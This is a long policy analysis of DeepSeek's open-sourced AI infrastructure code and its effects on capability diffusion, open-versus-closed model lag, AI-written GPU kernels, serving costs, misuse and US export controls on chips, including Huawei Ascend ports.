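Security efforts focus on weights because someone who steals them gets all the model's abilities at once and can remove its safeguards, without paying for the training. A thief with only the training code would still need data, chips and months of work. Similarly, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

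Of the four clauses, only OpenAI's mentions algorithmic secrets, and OpenAI said the restriction might be necessary once a model reached a high level of risk. Its 2025 revision relies more on general controls, such as giving employees only the access they need. The company's security work is broader than this might suggest. In a 2024 post on its research systems, OpenAI wrote that they must protect "model weights, algorithmic secrets, and other sensitive assets". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had also limited how many employees could learn about sensitive algorithms.

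Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also worried about know-how. He said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and consist of only a few lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that labs were doing far too little to protect such secrets. A better training method can improve every later model, so it can stay useful after a stolen model has become outdated.

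A company that isolates the cluster holding its weights also makes the code on that cluster harder to steal. But the clauses in the table are about theft. Publishing a kernel or a communication library is mostly an ordinary business decision, and none of the clauses calls for a risk assessment first.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks both call for stronger security when a model can greatly speed up AI research, since this could quickly lead to still more powerful models. Better infrastructure also speeds up research, though probably by much less. The frameworks don't cover it because their security requirements depend on tests of what a model can do, which don't apply to a kernel library.

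DeepSeek doesn't discuss this kind of risk in its public statements about its code either. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. That is striking for a company whose stated goal is AGI, but we can't tell from an investor meeting what its researchers discuss or test internally.

At Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on its open Qwen models, said that open models prevent price monopolies, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines and attract outside work on neglected areas such as minority languages and unusual chips. Liu was also more direct about the risks, warning that open release is irreversible and that the developer's external protections no longer apply, according to Yicai Global. The publisher of a downloaded model cannot block a dangerous user or add a filter, as a company that runs its own model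 can.

Liu doubts that restricting open models would solve the problem and prefers safeguards outside the model, including laws, industry standards and security infrastructure. These safeguards would help against misuse that depends on other services or physical materials. For example, a company that makes DNA can screen its orders whichever model a customer used. They would help less if a capable model caused harm faster than institutions could respond. Many of them also don't exist yet.

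Releasing infrastructure code is as irreversible, legally and practically, as releasing weights. DeepSeek can't withdraw the MIT licence from copies people already have. But old code usually loses value faster than old weights, because new chips need new kernels. Code also can't answer a dangerous question without a model. Liu's warning therefore applies to code mainly because code affects the cost of running models that others have released.

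### Is sooner better?

Gao Xi treats an earlier arrival of AGI as a benefit, but for people who think the technology is moving too fast, it is the main reason to object to open-sourcing this infrastructure. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Its signatories would be unlikely to welcome a release meant to save time.

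The argument for speed is that if AGI would lead to cures for common diseases, every month of delay means that people die who might have lived. Sharing methods also avoids duplicated work, which wastes chips and electricity. If one lab kept a large efficiency gain to itself, it might suddenly move far ahead, whereas sharing the gain would let governments and other labs see what is coming.

Opponents of faster development argue that it leaves less time for safety research and regulation. Cheaper training also helps every developer, including the least careful, and a lab that sees others catching up may cut its own testing short. Opponents therefore reject Gao's claim that it doesn't matter who develops AGI, because some developers might lose control of it or use it to gain power over others.

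A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose AGI brings the same benefit every month for T months, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Bringing AGI forward by one month adds one month of benefits but raises the chance of catastrophe by Δp. The change is worthwhile only if:

Δp × T < 1

Over 50 years, T is 600 months, so the extra risk must stay below about 0.17 percentage points for each month gained. Over 1,000 years, the limit falls to about 0.008 points. People who care mostly about those alive today will accept more risk than people who give equal weight to distant generations.

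The two sides also disagree about whether Δp is positive. Supporters of openness can point out that safety researchers use the same software. Universities and small non-profit groups can't afford to run the largest models inefficiently, so cheaper inference lets them test more models and run more experiments. Opponents reply that companies racing to improve capabilities own most computing power, so they will gain more from the same percentage saving.

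A communication library probably changes the date of AGI very little, if at all, but this doesn't settle the argument in favour of publishing. If the library brings AGI forward by only a day, both the benefit and the added risk are small. A lab can publish withheld code later but can never take published code back, which favours caution. However, while the lab withholds the code, people who would have used it have to do without it.

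## Do these releases spread frontier AI capabilities?

Infrastructure releases probably do more to spread the use of existing models than the ability to train new ones at the frontier. Better software makes chips more productive in both cases. But training a frontier model also requires a great many chips, good data and a training recipe, while a company that hosts an open-weight model uses one that someone else has already trained.

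### Effective compute

The number of chips a lab owns doesn't determine what it can train, because labs differ in how well they use them. Effective compute takes both into account. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Splitting training compute into its parts gives:

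effective compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Different releases change different factors:

| Release | Factor it changes |
|---|---|
| Matrix and attention kernels, communication libraries, DualPipe | Utilisation |
| FP8 kernels | Peak speed, because chips do eight-bit arithmetic faster |
| A file system with fast checkpoints | Time, because a run loses less work when hardware fails |
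| Versions of the code for Ascend or AMD | Chips, because the lab can use more kinds |
| Papers on model design and training | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Open weights | None, because the recipient doesn't have to train the model |

Utilisation and algorithmic efficiency are sometimes hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. With the original attention design, the memory needed to process them would have reduced utilisation almost to zero. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, solved this but made the model somewhat worse. Later designs, including DeepSeek's MLA, recovered most of the lost quality. MLA is an algorithm that raises utilisation, and FlashMLA helps only labs that adopt MLA.

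### What a 20% gain is worth

Suppose a small lab has 2,000 chips running at 30% utilisation, and published software raises this to 36%. The chips now do as much work as 2,400 did before. A large rival has the equivalent of 100,000 chips at 30%. The effect on the gap depends on whether the rival gains too:

| | Small lab | Rival | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 to 1 | 98,000 |
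| Both gain 20% | 2,400 | 120,000 | 50 to 1 | 117,600 |
| The rival already had such software | 2,400 | 100,000 | 42 to 1 | 97,600 |

In the last row, the rival's 100,000 already includes the benefit of its own software. The largest labs employ their own kernel engineers, so they probably gain less from a release than a newcomer does. But even if they gain nothing, the rival still leads the small lab by a factor of 42.

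*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, because it takes less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a more capable model. In the paper's illustration, the largest investor reaches a new capability first and has moved well ahead by the time further efficiency gains let a smaller developer reach it. The policy researchers Heim and Huang applied this to DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025. They expected the efficiency that let DeepSeek train the model on about 2,000 chips to help companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems.

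Higher chip utilisation would shorten a single training run by weeks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On 2,000 H100s, that would take 82 days at 30% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed and 68 days at 36%.

Another way to judge the gain is to compare it with the normal pace of progress. In its newsletter post, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, a 20% gain is worth:

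12 × ln(1.2) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 1 month

The guess is very uncertain, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year. Across that range, the gain would be worth between two and a half weeks and three months. Even the 41% gain that PyTorch and Nebius measured from DeepEP and eight-bit arithmetic together would be worth about eight weeks at the central rate.

Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a lab at 30% can gain at most a factor of 3.3 by improving it, and in practice much less, while algorithmic gains can keep multiplying.

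These figures assume the lab could already train the model at 30%. A newcomer with no software for expert parallelism might not be able to run a large MoE model at all, and would gain much more. But the fair comparison is with free alternatives such as Nvidia's NCCL and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which were public long before DeepEP.

### Secrets and engineering time

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that stealing the leading labs' methods, or "algorithmic secrets", would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger. He assumes that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year, so a two-year lead is worth ten times the chips and a four-year lead a hundred times. He estimates that US chip controls perhaps triple Chinese labs' computing costs.

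DeepSeek's code contains methods that another lab might have kept secret, such as its FP8 scaling and the DualPipe schedule. But Aschenbrenner worried mainly about new ways of training, such as self-play and synthetic data, that could keep progress going once labs run short of human-written text. A kernel library doesn't contain such methods. Gains of 20% are also small compared with a tenfold gain, which would take about thirteen of them multiplied together.

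DeepSeek had also described both methods in its V3 report, two months before it published the code. The code mostly saved others time. According to PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, an experienced engineer typically needs days or weeks to optimise a kernel. At two weeks each, the 26 kernels that run most layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take one engineer a year.

An engineer's annual salary is a small part of the cost of a large training run, but few engineers can write this kind of low-level code, and a delay can leave expensive chips idle. In April 2025, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* said that reproducing DeepSeek's kernels to test its efficiency claims would be slow and expensive. A few weeks later, the SGLang team used the published components to reach most of DeepSeek's serving speed.

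Published code may also save its users the computing power that went into developing it. Heim and Huang point out that a lab may need many chips to learn how to manage with few, because it finds efficient methods by trial and error. DeepSeek reportedly had access to far more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. Someone who downloads DeepGEMM gets the results of DeepSeek's experiments without repeating them.

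The saving doesn't last, however, because new chips need new kernels. DeepGEMM was slightly faster than Nvidia's own library on Hopper, but not on Blackwell. A lab that relies on published kernels therefore depends on DeepSeek, or someone else, to keep updating them.

### Where training efficiency came from

Two recent studies suggest that other things contributed more to progress in training than infrastructure did, so publishing infrastructure may not give away a large part of a lab's lead.

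Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

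Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. For the largest runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of about 3,360 times:

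352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. At a much smaller scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about twentyfold. Large developers have therefore benefited far more from algorithmic progress than small ones. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are extrapolated from the trend across several orders of magnitude.

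Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment from September 2026 that separates the effects of data and model design. The researchers trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from a wider range of material.

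Both studies measure efficiency in operations, so neither captures the gains from a better kernel, which performs the same number of operations in less time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel that saves time and energy. The podcast's researchers argue that model and systems work mattered mainly because it let labs use more compute. If so, large-scale gains require infrastructure, and it helps most at labs that already have a large cluster.

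The same distinction helps explain how DeepSeek did so well with so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and scores the model 126 on its capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146 with a fifth of the operations. Faster kernels can't have caused that difference directly, although they made each operation cheaper, which let DeepSeek run more experiments. Better data and methods are more likely causes. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be another, and the University of Virginia thought it likely that DeepSeek had used it.

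Labs publish training data less often than the other ingredients. A developer with DeepSeek's kernels and papers would still have to collect, filter and generate its own data.

### The lag between open and closed models

If the code released in 2025 had given open developers a large advantage, they should have moved closer to the closed frontier. Researchers usually measure the distance in time. In the version used by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag of an open model released on date D is:

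lag = D − T

In June 2026, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind closed models, measured from the date a closed model first reached the same score. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching GPT-5.4, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute:

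| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, from January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK institute's analysis of cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag between open models and the frontier doesn't seem to have shrunk since DeepSeek's Open Source Week in February 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It estimates the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public scores may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

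This is weak evidence against an effect, because closed labs could also use the published code and were adding chips at the same time. Without the releases, open models might have fallen further behind. Judging by the earlier calculation, though, the effect would be hard to see anyway. Even if only open developers gained 20%, their lag would shrink by about a month, no more than the difference between Epoch's two general estimates.

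The lag figures also don't fit Aschenbrenner's forecast very well. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall far behind. More than two years later, the measured lag is still only months. Secrets may still be valuable, since some may have leaked and distillation can pass on part of their benefit. The true gap may also be larger because, as Heim and Huang note, leading American companies keep some of their best capabilities private.

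Even if open models stay equally far behind the frontier, the capabilities that spread can be more dangerous or useful each year. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but by August 2026 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

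### AI systems that write kernels

Published kernels may become less valuable if anyone can have an AI system write new ones. The most promising area for gains is fast responses to a single user. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculates that an eight-GPU B200 server has enough memory bandwidth to give one user of GLM-5 about 3,047 tokens a second. Real systems are far slower, mainly because the GPU has to start and synchronise many separate kernels for each token.

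One remedy is a "megakernel", a single program that runs the whole model. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?*, describe a hand-written one that ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters about 50% faster than leading inference engines. A year later, Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reported that code from its AI agents ran Llama 3.2 1B at 2,118 tokens a second on a B200, 28% faster than the 1,649 that hand-written megakernels reached. If the model's weights take two bytes each, memory bandwidth limits the chip to roughly 3,200 tokens a second, so the agents' code reached about two thirds of the limit and the hand-written megakernels about half.

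Together AI sells inference and was testing its own product, but other researchers have found similar gains. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, gave five models 26 kernel-writing tasks on B200 GPUs. They scored each kernel by its speed relative to an early AI-written version:

| Model | Without design guidance | With design guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
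| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

Kernels written by human experts, chosen from projects such as vLLM and SGLang, scored 2.33, which makes GPT-6-Astra's kernels about 15% faster without guidance and 43% faster with it. *JustGoal* (2026) also reports an AI baseline that outperformed expert kernels.

The margin is smaller against the best existing code for heavily optimised operations. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) presents an agent that wrote attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell. Compared with the fastest available alternative for each test, the kernels were on average 1.10 times as fast on Hopper and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. On Blackwell they were faster in only 63 of 124 tests, and Nvidia's closed library was still faster for long prompts and for decoding in batches.

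Studies from earlier in 2026 were much less favourable. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven models on H200 GPUs with stricter checks and a faster baseline. GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the models beat PyTorch on average. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 30 operations from real inference services. The best agent reached 10.7% of the hardware's limit, and none matched the kernels already in use. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement since then, but the tests also measure different things.

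A fast kernel can also do little for a complete model. If an operation takes a share f of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, the whole model speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If an operation takes half of a model's running time, making its kernel 1.5 times as fast makes the whole model only 1.2 times as fast. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times in complete models. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. AI Infra Summit (2026) reports a gain of about 1% in training Gemini from AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for finding better algorithms.

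Communication between GPUs seems harder for agents than arithmetic on one GPU. Frontier models "can't write fast multi-GPU kernels (yet)", according to the title of a June 2026 Together AI report cited in *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026). If that still holds, a library like DeepEP will keep its value longer than one like DeepGEMM. But agents can already do more than write kernels. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeServe, whose agents build a whole inference engine for one model and one kind of hardware. The engines matched vLLM and SGLang on a common setup and were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones.

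Publication still matters with agents, because they learn from what engineers publish. In *D2K-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 almost exactly matched the experts' speed when given guidance that explained their designs in words, without their code. Yang and colleagues gave their own agent a library that included 298 files of reference kernels, and in a case study the agent's kernels outperformed hand-tuned attention kernels. A good description may soon be nearly as useful as the code. DeepSeek has described the cache manager and load balancer it left out of DeepInfer, so withholding their code may protect them less than it would have in 2025.

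The labs with the best models may gain the most from this. Guidance raised the scores of the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by 19% and 14%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. Searching for good kernels also takes computing power. In the tests by Oliaro and colleagues, five agents used a total of 6,900 agent-hours.

### Serving open models

The releases probably matter more for serving models than for training them. A host needs only DeepSeek's weights and enough GPUs to run them, not its data, recipe or training cluster. The cost of running the model determines who can offer it and at what price.

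Prices suggest efficient serving makes a large difference. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that in July 2026 the median open frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper. Prices include profit margins, and V4 Flash is a fairly small model, so infrastructure accounts for only part of the difference. But open weights alone don't guarantee a low price.

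More efficient serving can also free chips for training. According to Heim and Huang, AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power for deployment. Suppose a lab uses 70% of its chips to serve users and 30% for training. If new software lets it serve the same users 1.5 times as efficiently, serving takes 47% of the chips. The lab can then use 53% for training, which is 78% more than before and far more than it would gain from a 20% improvement in training utilisation. The benefit disappears if cheaper answers attract enough new users to fill the spare chips.

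Inference is also becoming a larger part of training. Labs use models to generate synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning a model writes many answers so that the training software can reward the good ones. A faster inference engine speeds up both.

These benefits go mainly to organisations with large clusters, since DeepInfer's smallest efficient deployment uses 128 GPUs. A person with one graphics card gains more from small models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on consumer GPUs match the performance of frontier models within a year. Communication libraries for large clusters contribute little to this.

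### Misuse of open weights

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so cheaper serving lowers the cost of harmful uses too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

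If the whole cost were computing, software that doubled serving efficiency would reduce it to $500. This would hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target, who would pay either price. The saving matters more for misuse that depends on volume. A scam that earns an average of two cents per conversation would lose money if the model cost three cents per conversation, but make a profit if it cost one and a half. Heim and Huang similarly argue that limited computing power can hold back mass surveillance but does much less to prevent uses that need only one copy of a model.

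When a dangerous capability becomes public depends mostly on who trains and releases the weights. For cyber attacks, defenders currently have perhaps four to seven months between the first closed model with a capability and the first open one. Infrastructure code could shorten that lag by helping open developers train sooner, but a 20% gain would probably shorten it by only a few weeks.

Most criminals also lack the GPUs to run a large model efficiently, so they would have to rent access from a host, which can monitor its customers and block suspicious ones. But better public software makes it easier for new companies to become hosts, and some may check their customers less carefully than established hosts do.

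## Do these releases weaken export controls on AI chips?

Infrastructure releases probably weaken US export controls a little. They help Chinese labs get more work out of the chips they have, and DeepSeek's newest code makes Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use. But Huawei produces few chips compared with Nvidia, and software can't increase that number. The controls apply mainly to hardware and barely restrict published code.

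### What the controls restrict

The United States restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into them, and to the machines that make both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its main test for a chip is total processing power (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

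Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to sell China an AI chip that scores 4,800 or more, where the score is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H100 performs about 1,990 trillion 8-bit (FP8) operations a second, so it scores about 16,000.

The US government has tightened and loosened the rules since then. BIS added HBM to the controls in December 2024. In May 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, and promised a replacement, according to the legal briefing *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Chinese labs were still short of chips in October, when *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) said that DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed.

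### The exemption for published code

Software that anyone may download and pass on is generally outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website. The developer then needs no export licence, even if someone at Huawei, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, downloads it.

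Code under the MIT or Apache licence easily fits this definition. A free program whose terms forbid redistribution may not fit it and could therefore fall under the EAR, although many programs under the EAR still don't need an export licence for China.

The rule has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun, but neither matters much for kernels or communication libraries. More importantly, the exemption covers only what a developer has published. If an American company improves DeepEP and sends the private version to a Chinese customer, § 734.7 doesn't cover the changes.

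### Working on code for Ascend chips

The law is less clear for people who contribute to Ascend code, because the chips themselves may be illegal to use. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars people from dealing with an item if they know of an export violation connected with it. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the list of forbidden activities, which includes "use" and "otherwise service, in whole or in part".

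US rules can apply to a Huawei chip even though a Chinese company designed it. According to BIS, the EAR cover some foreign goods from factories that depend on specified American technology or software. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that Ascend chips were probably developed or produced in breach of US controls, and that companies using them therefore risk enforcement action. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the warning was addressed to companies in the United States and abroad.

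BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the presumption also covers any other Chinese-designed chip that meets the control thresholds. DeepSeek's new code is for the Ascend 950, which Huawei launched later. It performs about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, giving it a TPP of about 8,000, so the presumption probably applies to it too.

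For common tasks, the rules seem to work out as follows:

| Activity | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Downloading or studying published Ascend code | Outside the EAR |
| Publishing an Ascend kernel without using the chip | The code is outside the EAR, but writing it might count as servicing the chips |
| Testing a kernel on an Ascend chip, including a rented one | "Use", which BIS warns against |
| Privately tuning a Chinese lab's unpublished code | No exemption for the code, and possibly servicing as well |

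The second row is the hardest to settle. Most of the other verbs in the prohibition concern handling or trading goods, so reading "service" to cover a kernel that someone posts online would be a stretch. But an engineer who fixes a bug for a known Ascend cluster comes closer to maintaining the machines. The law firm Freshfields adds that the prohibition also applies to people who only have reason to know of a violation. Since BIS has published its suspicions, a contributor could hardly claim to have had no reason to know.

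BIS also said it did not intend to act against people who obtain a chip only to analyse its technical capabilities. That should protect someone who benchmarks an Ascend once, but it less clearly protects a developer who tests every change on one. For example, the maintainers of vLLM's Ascend plugin could review a patch from the United States but would take a risk by running it on the chip.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS also restricts how Americans can help train AI models for companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Whether this applies depends on what the person knows about how the model will be used, and the main concerns are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Publishing a general-purpose kernel is unlikely to trigger the restriction, but working directly with a military customer might.

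### Getting more from weaker chips

Efficient code can make up for some of the limits that export controls impose, and the H800 is the clearest case. The first controls, from October 2022, applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore cut the H800's NVLink speed to less than half of the H100's without changing its main arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek trained V3 on these chips. It avoided much of the slowdown from their slow links by sending fewer copies of each token and using DualPipe. A year after the first controls, BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion, so the H800 needed a licence too.

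Software can do less to offset a limit on arithmetic, because it can't make a chip exceed its peak speed. DeepGEMM reached 1,550 trillion FP8 operations a second on the H800. Even a perfect kernel on the Ascend 950 would reach about 1,000 trillion, or 65% as many.

### Lowering the cost of leaving CUDA

Published code can also make it easier to stop using Nvidia's chips. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a lab that switches to Ascend has to rewrite its kernels, tune them again and check that its models still give the same answers. If another lab has already published Ascend versions of its kernels, much of that work is done.

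Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA but thinks it could catch up. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI labs kept finding its weak points. Chinese labs could do the same for CANN, and because they often publish their code, Huawei could see exactly what they need. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun.

DeepSeek and Huawei had earlier work to build on in September 2026. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp a year earlier, Huawei's engineers and the vLLM-Ascend community quickly added support for it, Tom's Hardware reported. Two other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon and Hygon, did the same for their own products.

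Huawei has also open-sourced part of its compiler and a version of Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. It offered internships and rewards to outsiders who contribute. Engineers who know Triton can now use some of the same skills on Huawei's Ascend chips, so an American lab's release has helped Huawei too.

### The September 2026 Ascend release

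On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a version of TileLang for Ascend chips, along with Ascend versions of DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect. Researchers at Peking University started TileLang. In TileLang, a programmer describes a kernel as operations on tiles, such as copying two tiles into fast memory and multiplying them, and the compiler works out many of the chip-specific details. The Ascend version compiles to Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level language.

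DeepSeek wants TileLang to become a common foundation for Chinese chips. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, 龙 quotes DeepSeek's view that a new, self-controlled GPU software ecosystem first needs a general high-level language that is easy to program and can reach the hardware's limits. DeepSeek first tried the approach on Nvidia chips. TileLang then supplied most of the kernels for training the V4 models, according to the statement 龙 quotes, and every TileLang kernel DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

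Moving a kernel from Nvidia to Ascend takes more than translating the code, because the chips are organized differently. An Nvidia SM contains both tensor cores and general-purpose arithmetic units, while an Ascend chip has separate cores for matrix and vector work. The 950PR that Shan and Patel examined has 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores. An FP8 kernel on Ascend has to divide its work between them, for example by multiplying on the matrix cores and rescaling on the vector cores. DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP in separate repositories, which suggests that they share relatively little code with the Nvidia versions.

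DeepSeek said Huawei fully supported the work. The two companies also worked together on a system that joins 128 Ascend 950 chips, tuning its computation and communication. DeepSeek recommends groups of 64 to 128 chips for decoding with DeepInfer, so this system could hold an entire group on one fast network.

There is good evidence that the combination works for serving. In April, DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped large Ascend 950PR systems in quantity, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. By December, the Ascend 950 was carrying substantial production traffic. In DeepSeek's two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode. The service was fast, but these figures don't show whether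 it was cheap, because DeepSeek didn't say how many chips it used.

The evidence on training is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, without saying for how much of the work. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Fast versions of every kernel remove one obstacle, but a large run also needs thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks.

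### How close to the hardware's limits?

DeepSeek says its Ascend components came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell which limit DeepSeek meant. A decoding kernel, for example, can use nearly all of a chip's memory bandwidth but only a tenth of its arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek also chose the tests, and its earlier results for DeepGEMM on the H800 ranged from 10% to 78% of peak, depending on matrix shape.

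Shan and Patel provide some of the independent measurements that a proper check would need. They ran small programs on a 950PR to test its memory and cores. Reading from memory took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work and 182 nanoseconds with 56. With 64 blocks it took 391 nanoseconds, probably because the chip has only 56 vector cores and the remaining blocks had to wait. An engineer who knows this can avoid dividing a job into slightly more blocks than the chip has cores.

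These measurements cover only the chip. To test DeepSeek's statement, someone would have to measure the speed of its published kernels as a fraction of the same chip's limits. The exact model matters because Huawei sells many versions of the 950 with different core counts and amounts of memory. A speed that is 90% of one version's peak might exceed the peak of another.

### UBEP: Huawei's work on communication

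Huawei has been improving its communication software separately from DeepSeek. Its CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each made of two dies, through two layers of switches. The network can carry about 392 gigabytes a second, but software has not made full use of it. SGLang's *sgl kernel npu* documents an earlier Ascend port of DeepEP, unrelated to DeepSeek's own. That port moved 146 gigabytes a second in a dispatch among 8 participants and 102 among 32. Even if SGLang counted each die separately, the larger test used only about half of the available bandwidth.

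In *UBEP*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Nanjing University and Huawei attribute much of the lost time to waiting. They studied CANN EP, Huawei's existing library, which follows DeepEP's general design. CANN EP runs dispatch as a series of stages, and every vector core must finish one stage before any can start the next. The resulting pauses hardly matter on a slow network, where the transfers take so long, but on CloudMatrix384 the pauses alone can take about 15% of the total time.

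UBEP makes three changes:

- **Dividing the work.** About half of the vector cores can fill the network, so UBEP assigns most cores to sending tokens while others count tokens and calculate where each one belongs. The two jobs run at the same time.
- **Combining data and signals.** The hardware guarantees that a block of 512 bytes arrives all at once. UBEP can put a 32-byte signal in the same block as 480 bytes of data, so the receiver knows that the data have arrived when it sees the signal. This uses 6% of the bandwidth. Another version avoids that cost by filling the receiving memory with a known value and watching for it to change.
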